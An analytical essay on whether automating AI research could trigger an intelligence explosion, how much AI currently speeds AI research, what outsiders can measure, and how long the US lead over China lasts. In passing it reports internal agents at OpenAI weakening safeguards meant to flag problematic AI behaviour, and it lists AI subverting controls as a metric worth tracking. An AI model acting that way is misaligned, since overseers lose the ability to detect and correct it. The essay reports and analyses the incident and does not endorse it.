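A year and a half earlier, Eth and Davidson reached a more favourable answer in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). They argued that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and produce extremely fast progress without more chips. Tadepalli's comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their estimates of the return to research as 1 to 4.

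The main difference is that Eth and Davidson assume AI has already fully automated AI research. The supply of researchers is then the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on them. If the software becomes 1% more efficient, the same chips run 1% more researchers, so the second and third terms of the condition multiply to 1 instead of today's 0.6. Acceleration then requires only a return to research above 1, and almost all of Eth and Davidson's range is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a return of exactly 1, which would be at the threshold.

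The two results are therefore compatible, because the loop may be too weak while AI does part of the research and strong enough once AI does all of it. The remaining disagreement is over whether and when full automation will arrive, and how large the return to research is. Even with today's loop, a return of about 1.7 would be enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

The higher estimates of the return may be too high. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, trace the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. Past studies often measured research input by the number of researchers. But companies were also buying more chips for experiments, and if those chips contributed to the progress, researchers alone would achieve less than these studies imply.

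Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions another assumption, that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. A million automated researchers may not find a million useful things to do at once. The author still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but considers the usual evidence for that conclusion weaker than it looks.

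Ord adds that this models only an explosion in labour, in which AI runs more and more copies of a researcher as good as a human, but the copies don't get smarter. A company could also work on making the AI smarter, so Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound.

### More copies or better ones

Tadepalli objects to treating quantity and quality as interchangeable. In the usual models, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks AI can do at all (capability) from its output per unit of compute on those tasks (efficiency).

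AI research can sustain its own acceleration only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little compute for the tasks it can already do, but the tasks that still need people slow the research down. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the first rate from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes in half of its attempts. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how METR's test tasks vary in length, each doubling would let AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of this growth to software and the rest to more training compute.

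On central estimates, capability improves about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires, and efficiency only 1.07 times as fast. Both improved fast enough in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the input ranges chosen. The finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck is more robust, and better data on efficiency would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

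This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself, because Tadepalli asks whether it eventually would if both kinds of improvement continued at recent rates.

Tadepalli also suggests that governments that want to pace AI should limit efficiency gains first. On the central estimate, lowering the return by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion. But plausible values for the return range from 0.45 to 2.52, so a regulator couldn't tell whether the necessary reduction was 6%, 60% or zero.

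### What could break the loop

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which may be the largest obstacle. A company could have millions of automated researchers with good ideas but not enough chips to test them. How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Researchers might design experiments more carefully, or learn from small runs what they now learn from large ones.

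In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, and at 0 the two are useful only in fixed proportions. They looked at the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, this would suggest that one can replace the other.

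In Whitfill and Wu's first model, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58, so compute need not hold back the loop. Their second model counts the experiments a company can afford at close to the size of its best model. The cost of these experiments has risen faster than wages because the best models keep getting bigger. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At 0, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and an explosion could happen only if algorithms were already improving so easily that human researchers would set one off on their own. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

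Neither number deserves much confidence, because both rest on only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time. They assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. (Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in the same year that puts research compute at nine times the compute of final training runs.) A constant ratio also means that a company always has the compute to run the same number of frontier-sized experiments, which accounts for much of the second result. The first result is fragile too, and fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

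The two models rest on different assumptions about how large a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need, so AI could keep speeding experiments up. In Whitfill and Wu's second model this doesn't help, because better algorithms also make the frontier model more powerful, and a test at the frontier still takes the same share of the company's chips. Eth and Davidson's argument holds if AI learns to predict the results of large runs from ever smaller ones. A company could test that directly by giving some teams extra researchers and others extra compute, though this would be expensive.

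The need for human judgement could also slow the loop. Under Amdahl's law, AI that does 60% of the work instantly can speed up research at most two and a half times, as in the earlier coding example. Tadepalli's central estimate puts the limit at about tenfold for the same 60%, because research can to some extent rely more on what AI does well and less on what it does badly. Both limits rise as AI takes over more of the work. But choosing which problems are worth pursuing may be among the last things AI learns, and a few people with good research taste could then limit how fast a very large number of machines make progress.

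Data may run short as well. Some researchers think most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering web text more carefully probably gives a one-time gain. Practice environments for training agents are easier to keep producing, and AI can help build them.

AI's own contributions may also reach diminishing returns quickly. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but almost none after a few thousand dollars of spending, while money spent on people kept producing gains. This was a single run on a single problem, and better models may get further, but it suggests that giving today's agents more compute is a poor substitute for making them more capable.

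The length of each cycle limits the speed of any intelligence explosion. Training a large model from scratch takes months, and nobody can use it to build the next one until it is finished. If each cycle in Burtsev's model multiplies a small extra gain by 1.5, that gain grows about 2.3-fold in a year with six-month cycles and 130-fold with one-month cycles. Ord shows that capability can't approach infinity in finite time unless the cycle time shrinks towards zero, and he expects very rapid growth to end when companies can't shorten the cycle any further. Eth and Davidson think long training times might be avoidable. But a state would probably still have at least a few months between generations unless somebody learns to improve models without retraining them.

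### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of model development much more than others, and this alone could produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose that training requires two processes whose compute costs add up, and that their efficiencies are A1 and A2. The overall efficiency A then follows

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If both processes start at 1, A is 0.5. If AI then makes the second process ten times as efficient, A rises to 0.91, a gain of 82%. Another tenfold improvement raises A only to 0.99. A 100-fold gain in the second process has therefore not quite doubled A, and no further gain in that process alone could, even though the AI would look extremely productive to people inside the company.

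Some parts of AI research have limited room for improvement. Kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip, can at most double in efficiency if they already use half of the chip's computing capacity. AI is likely to do well at improving kernels because a program can check within minutes whether new code is faster. New model designs are harder to test but might allow much larger gains.

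Burtsev's model gives a similar result for the loop as a whole. The loop can pass the threshold, amplify gains for a while, and drop back as the remaining ideas get harder. A new research approach can then start another period of growth. Acceleration might therefore come in spurts, and observers abroad would find it hard to tell the start of a short spurt from the start of an explosion.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

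Cunningham and colleagues split capability into a narrow kind, which helps with AI research, and a broad kind, which raises economic output. Of the two, only narrow capability affects whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates. For broad capability to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving it fast enough. They might stop doing so if, for example, real-world tasks need data that the laboratory can't generate.

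They expect a narrow acceleration to come first. A state might then see breakthroughs in computational chemistry and sudden gains in cyber capability, which is largely software, while its logistics and diplomacy changed slowly. If so, a lead in effective compute, which advocates of racing care about, would not reliably indicate a lead in power.

However, a narrow system optimizing for benchmarks could discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Either would help it with the messy tasks that had held it back.

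### Revenue, chips and other companies

The analysis so far assumes a fixed supply of chips. Over a longer period, more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the core loop, and the total must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. If the core loop contributes about 0.6, the economic loops would have to contribute more than about 0.4.

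The feedback loops are probably still weak for a whole economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The loop is clearly stronger for a single AI company, since the industry's revenue has grown about threefold a year. But investors still provide much of the money, so for now the loop depends heavily on what they expect AI to earn. One company can also buy chips that a competitor would have bought, whereas the industry has to wait for new factories.

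*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector also makes research in other sectors more productive. Growth becomes explosive if these links and the economic loop together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this as long as AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Like Eth and Davidson's estimate, the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which no company has achieved.

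The slower feedback loops, which run through chip design and production, may be more dependable than the software loop. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. The chance is about 65% for AI that designs better chips and 80% for AI that helps to produce more of them. These figures are judgements, and all three assume that AI research has already been automated. If they are roughly right, a country with weaker software but the ability to build chip factories quickly would also have a serious chance of accelerating, though it would take years.

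Companies also learn from each other. Burtsev shows that several laboratories can pass the threshold together when none of them would do so alone. For example, two laboratories might each have a loop with a strength of 0.7 and gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements, through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs. The combined strength is 1.1, so progress accelerates in both. If they stopped sharing, each would fall back to 0.7, below the threshold. A state that makes its laboratories keep secrets from one another to protect its lead could therefore weaken the loop it is relying on.

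## How much AI speeds up AI research today

The estimate that each point of capability adds 9% to research productivity, short of the 15% needed, came mostly from one company's staff describing their own work. By late 2026, other evidence included usage logs, tests against human experts, wider surveys and controlled trials. The measured effects range from making people slightly slower to making them more than ten times as fast. Much of that range comes from measuring different things, only some of which are directly relevant to how fast AI improves.

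### Why faster tasks don't mean equally fast progress

A research project that takes 20 days without AI might involve ten days of writing and debugging code and ten days of waiting for experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to try next. If AI made the coding ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the project would take 1 + 10 = 11 days, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only twice as fast. If AI made the coding ten times as fast and the other work just 20% faster, the project would take 9.3 days, making it 2.1 times as fast.

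A researcher can use the nine spare days to start another project, but that project also needs chips for its experiments, and somebody has to decide whether it is worth doing. Measuring AI's effect on coding is therefore of little use for estimating progress without also measuring the rest of the research process.

### What the companies record

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, and that success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running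 finished models.

A 46% success rate saves less than 46% of the time, because someone has to check each attempt. If a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the person redoes every failure from scratch, the average task takes 20 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or just under two hours. That is about 1.5 times as fast. In practice, people often step in to help when an agent gets stuck instead of starting again. In an earlier instalment from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

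The rise from 23% to 46% also can't be attributed to better models alone, because OpenAI's researchers may have changed what they delegate. If 30% of their requests were for monitoring and 70% for serving code, the overall success rate would be 41%. Reversing those shares would raise it to 63% with the same agents. The rise could also understate the models' improvement, since people tend to give harder work to agents they trust more. OpenAI did see its researchers delegate longer and more complex tasks over the year, though high-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents produced.

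Researchers' use of AI has grown much faster than their success with it. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices; in October, the figure was $2,400. Emberson reports the same trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. But these figures measure inputs to research. An agent can run all night on a useless experiment, and part of the rise in spending came from switching to more expensive models.

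A hypothetical question in OpenAI's survey of 101 people is more informative than the spending. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, 60 people with agents would do about as much as 100 without them, making each person about 1.7 times as productive. The true figure would be lower if the last people on a team add less than the first, as they do in most models of research.

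The people OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and agents' research judgement. They said people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked about, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. This is an early sign of AI contributing to the half of the project that coding tools hardly help with.

At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been flat for four years before it began to rise in 2025. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their value. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made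 over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But without Claude, the company would probably have left the errors unfixed, so the estimate doesn't mean it saved four years of work.

Anthropic later published an index of who leads its AI research and development. The index counts Claude as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Even if that 26% took no time, the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from AI's help with work that people still lead. Claude produced some of the ratings behind the index, so the 26% figure also depends on how well Claude can judge its own contribution.

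### Tests against human experts

Choosing good experiments belongs to the slower half of the 20-day project, so a test of that skill is particularly useful. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it separately from coding. It used eight open-ended tasks in areas such as curating training data and fine-tuning models, and gave each participant 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Human and AI participants could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. At least two of the 24 recruited experts attempted each task, and *TasteVal* compared the models with the best human attempt.

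A model's score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. A model that needs 20 hours where the expert needs 40 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight.

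If the slower ten days of the project were all experiments, a 2.3-fold saving would cut them to 4.3 days. With one day of coding, the project would be 3.7 times as fast, compared with 1.8 times from coding help alone. A laboratory probably can't get that much yet, because TasteVal's tasks fit on one chip and have a clear score that takes minutes to compute, while frontier research often has neither advantage. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the score of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is in the expected direction, but four tasks are too few for it to be statistically significant, and the experts had never tried the harder version.

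The models also tended not to check whether a gain was due to chance, which would be expensive in a real laboratory. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, rarely repeated an experiment to find out. The best human participants began by measuring how much results vary by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

TasteVal finds quite different rates of progress depending on the measure. The best models' score for computing time saved has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their score for the quality of the final result has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. These trends are compatible because gains come more slowly towards the end of a run, so a somewhat better researcher can reach the expert's result in half the time and still finish only a little ahead.

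A forecast therefore depends heavily on which trend it uses. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes taste improves as fast in frontier laboratories as on their tasks.

TasteVal also looked for original ideas. None of the 540 solutions by AI models had a major component that didn't already exist in the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' solutions. The experts mostly combined published methods, as the better models did. TasteVal therefore can't show who is better at inventing something new, and it doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on.

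Anthropic runs its own tests of both execution and judgement. In one, Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against treating 52 times as the speed-up for real training. The comparison between models is more useful, and shows very fast progress on a task with a fixed goal.

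To test research judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models for the next step without showing them what happened afterwards. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model that does better than researchers when they have taken a wrong turn is useful as an adviser, but a laboratory that let it make every decision might still lose more than it gained.

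### Surveys and trials

Workers in a broader range of jobs report smaller gains than Anthropic's researchers, whose median estimate was about fourfold. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including academics, software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

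For AI strategy, value is the better measure, though people find it harder to judge. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. METR also checked seven respondents who gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. It could see the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They know the research on how badly people judge their own productivity, which may have made them more accurate or too cautious.

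The best-known piece of that research is METR's randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers in early 2025. Bachel and Malina recount in *Nobody Will Work Without AI Now. Nobody Can Estimate Anything Either* that the developers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, but it is still good evidence that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. In the 2026 survey, the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, around when AI was slowing the trial's developers down.

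METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. For some of the original developers, AI seemed to cut the time per task by about 18%, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more. In February 2026, METR called the new data unreliable, mostly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who gain the most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so the trial would underestimate the average gain without them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and couldn't reliably measure the time of people who ran several agents at once. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than the year before.

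Measuring how much AI speeds up research will get harder as AI improves. A proper comparison needs people to do some tasks without AI, and the more useful AI becomes, the more people lose by working without it and the fewer agree to do so. Records of assisted work are easier to collect, but they don't show how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. In a January 2026 study of seven of its own technical staff, METR estimated from transcripts that Claude Code sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The study describes this as a soft upper limit on their real gain, because people use an agent where it helps most.

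### Measuring progress itself

None of these methods measures whether better AI is arriving sooner. In November 2026, METR published an outside assessment that tried to measure this for Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI, the company's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

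Anthropic's figures are smaller for measures closer to what a government cares about. Its engineers merged eight times as much code, its researchers thought they produced four times as much, and its models improved about twice as fast. The assessment behind the last figure dates from October, when staff had better tools than in the spring, so the order of the measurements doesn't explain the drop. The 20-day project roughly explains it, because doing half the work ten times as fast makes the whole about twice as fast.

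At 1.9 times the old rate, a year of progress takes a little over six months. That is already a large effect, but METR's assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic was adding staff and chips at the same time. Progress may also be faster on tasks with clear answers than on messier ones. The 1.9 figure is probably the best single estimate available of AI's effect on the pace of AI development, but it can't show whether the acceleration would continue with a fixed supply of people and chips.

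Outsiders can look for the same pattern in public results. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability clearly began improving faster around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. But coding agents came into wide use only in 2025, so at least the start of the acceleration must have come from a new way of building models rather than from automated research. A foreign analyst who sees only the capability trend can't tell which of these caused it.

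### What a foreign government could see

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes that companies track more than a dozen quantities. Some concern how much of the research AI does, and others concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much human oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The paper doesn't treat any single metric as reliable by itself. For example, it would be cause for concern if a company let AI make more of its high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work.

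A foreign government could observe very little of this directly.

| Proposed metric | What a foreign government could observe |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | It can test released models, but not those in internal use |
| Trials comparing people and AI | It can run its own with released models |
| Staff surveys | Only what the company publishes |
| Number of researchers | A rough estimate from public sources |
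| Division of compute between uses | Total capacity fairly well, the division poorly |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff | A rough guess, from estimates of staff and chips |
| How researchers spend their time | Almost nothing without a leak or a spy |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and its access permissions | Almost nothing without a leak or a spy |
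| Cases of AI subverting controls | Those the company discloses, or that do damage outside it |
| Reviews of how well oversight worked | Only what the company publishes |

Chan and colleagues think that outside groups could start with headcount and the distribution of compute, which they can estimate from public sources. Both are useful over years, since a company whose research speeds up while its headcount stays flat has probably automated something, but they could easily mislead over months. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI placed new security restrictions on its Astra model, and within a week the number of chips used for Astra-class reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell by 59%. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers moved other models onto the chips, which offset about 85% of the drop, so a satellite or a power meter would have shown a data centre running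 much as before.

Foreign governments therefore depend heavily on what companies choose to say. OpenAI disclosed in October that two internal agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, and outsiders would probably not have found out otherwise. METR's assessment of Anthropic is public, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Companies have reasons to exaggerate automation to investors and to play it down to regulators, so a foreign government can't assume that their statements are biased in only one direction and correct for that.

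The published numbers are also hard to compare across countries. MiniMax's 80% share of AI-written code is almost the same as Anthropic's, but that doesn't show that the companies are about level in the AI race. The share depends on what a company counts as code and how much of it is routine, and it doesn't indicate whether the next model will be any better.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for a shorter list of data that would be more useful for judging the loop. They want to know how fast algorithms improve inside each laboratory, how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and inference, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Rival governments would want the same data, so companies have a reason to keep it private and their own governments have a reason to let them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the sensitive metrics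 in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. The US government would then know much more about American laboratories, but the Chinese government would still have to judge them mostly by their released models, which the companies would already have used in their own research.

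## How long a national lead lasts

Analysts elsewhere also have to estimate the gap between the two countries from released models alone. By that measure, the American lead in late 2026 was two to nine months, depending on the test and the date. If AI research accelerates, even a lead that short could become valuable, but only if the gains stay in the country that makes them.

### The measured gap

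Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models of different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score and counted the days in between. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

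The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew daily because nobody released a better open-weight model. It would have been shorter if Raschka had used the date when customers first got access to the model. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot began selling access on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same score.

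The best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's general capability index. Raschka's figures for earlier flagship models show no steady trend. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

The gap looks wider in cybersecurity, where it probably matters more to governments. Barry's October estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had since reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

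The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of offensive cyber skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the gap has broadly held since. Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5, a model from June, on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

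The choice of test can affect the measured lead as much as the choice of subject. *How far behind are open models?* combined results from 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which raises its score more than its general ability. A government that wants to know how a rival's model would handle an unfamiliar problem should probably give more weight to the private tests.

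### What released models leave out

These figures exclude unreleased models. Suppose an American company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it. Three months after that release, a Chinese company releases a matching model that it finished a month earlier. The measured lag is three months, but the Chinese company finished its model six months after the American company did. In general, the real lag is the measured lag plus the time the leader holds its model back, minus the time the follower holds back its own.

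The leader usually has more reason than its rivals to delay releasing a model, either to test a dangerous model for longer or to keep it for its own research. The unreleased model is also the one that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

The measured gap between American and Chinese models could shrink while the real gap grows. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models in November. If other American companies also stop releasing their best models while Moonshot keeps publishing, Chinese models will appear to catch up even if American research has sped up.

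There is also an error in the other direction, because open-weight models aren't the same as Chinese models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far as Kimi. Anthropic observes that Chinese companies seem to be moving towards keeping their best models proprietary, and those may be better than anything they publish. *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, compares the countries directly and puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead. I would treat that as a reasonable central range, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

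### How a lead leaks

Ideas usually spread between countries through published research. Releasing a product also shows competitors what is possible, even if the company publishes no details. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without fully explaining how it had trained it, and DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, the following January. Ideas also spread from China to the United States. Anyone can download the Chinese model Kimi K3 and study its design, including American companies with far more chips to try it on.

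Migration by researchers currently seems to help the leading country. Wang writes that many researchers from China join American laboratories for higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues. If some of them later went home, they would take a great deal of knowledge that no export control covers, such as which promising ideas had failed.

Distillation is the most contested channel. Anthropic says that laboratories in China have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its access controls and collect model outputs on a large scale. OpenAI, Google and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, have also condemned the practice. These companies all have a commercial interest, but Anthropic also cites Chinese sources. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation a "back door" that Chinese laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher said it let them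 skip building their own data pipelines.

It is much less clear how much Chinese models owe to distillation. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) recounts in *After Two Quiet Months for Chinese Models, Has Kimi K3.1 Pro Saved Face?* that Chinese companies released no flagship models for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences, and that many people took this as an admission that the companies had relied on distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro then scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot had already denied that distillation explained the success of Kimi K3, and credited changes to the model's architecture and training.

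She Zongming considers the new model a counterexample to the claim that all Chinese progress comes from distillation. It is good evidence against a claim that strong, but Moonshot may still have used some distillation. It could have collected outputs before the defences improved, or found a way past them, and a model with an original architecture can still learn from another model's answers. A better test would be whether Chinese models keep pace through 2027 with the defences in place.

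Public evidence is weakest for the theft of model weights. Anthropic's account of how Chinese companies keep up covers smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, but no theft of a frontier model. That doesn't rule one out, since a victim might not notice or might prefer to keep quiet. Unlike distillation, a theft would eliminate the lag at once, but only for the stolen model, and the lag would grow again as the leader developed new models. The thief's engineers would also need time to learn how to improve a model they hadn't built.

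### Chips

Compute is harder to copy than an idea, and the United States has a large lead in it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. This ratio of roughly seven to one matches Wang's estimate.

New capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a seventh as much compute is about two years behind, since 2.5 squared is a little over 6. Yet Chinese models trail by months. Leaks may explain part of the difference, and Chinese engineers may get more out of each chip. Several competing American laboratories also split their country's compute advantage and use much of it to serve customers. Nobody knows how much each factor contributes, so it is hard to predict how far the lead would grow if the leaks stopped.

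China can't soon make up the shortage at home. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower. Anthropic cites an analysis with the same figure for 2026 and 2% for 2027. Huawei plans to put more computing power into each chip, connect many more chips into a single system and improve the software that runs on them. Somala and Bye expect large gains by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, because export controls constrain the most important ways of increasing its output. Chinese manufacturers can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines and can't yet produce high-bandwidth memory in large quantities.

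Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The site can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computers, but it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, so its computing capacity is limited mainly by the number and quality of its chips.

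Fast growth in chip deliveries makes export controls more powerful than slow growth would. If deliveries keep growing 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of all capacity delivered is less than a year old. A country that received no new chips for a year would therefore lose about 60% of its share of the world total, even though its existing chips still worked. Loopholes also matter more, because a country that finds one can rebuild most of its position with only a year or two of purchases.

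### Smuggling, renting and the controls at the end of 2026

US controls cover the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Anthropic's May 2026 paper lists several ways around them. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. US officials and news reports said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned chips. The charges are allegations and smuggling is hidden, so its overall scale remains uncertain. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 and was reinstated less than two weeks later. He told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News.

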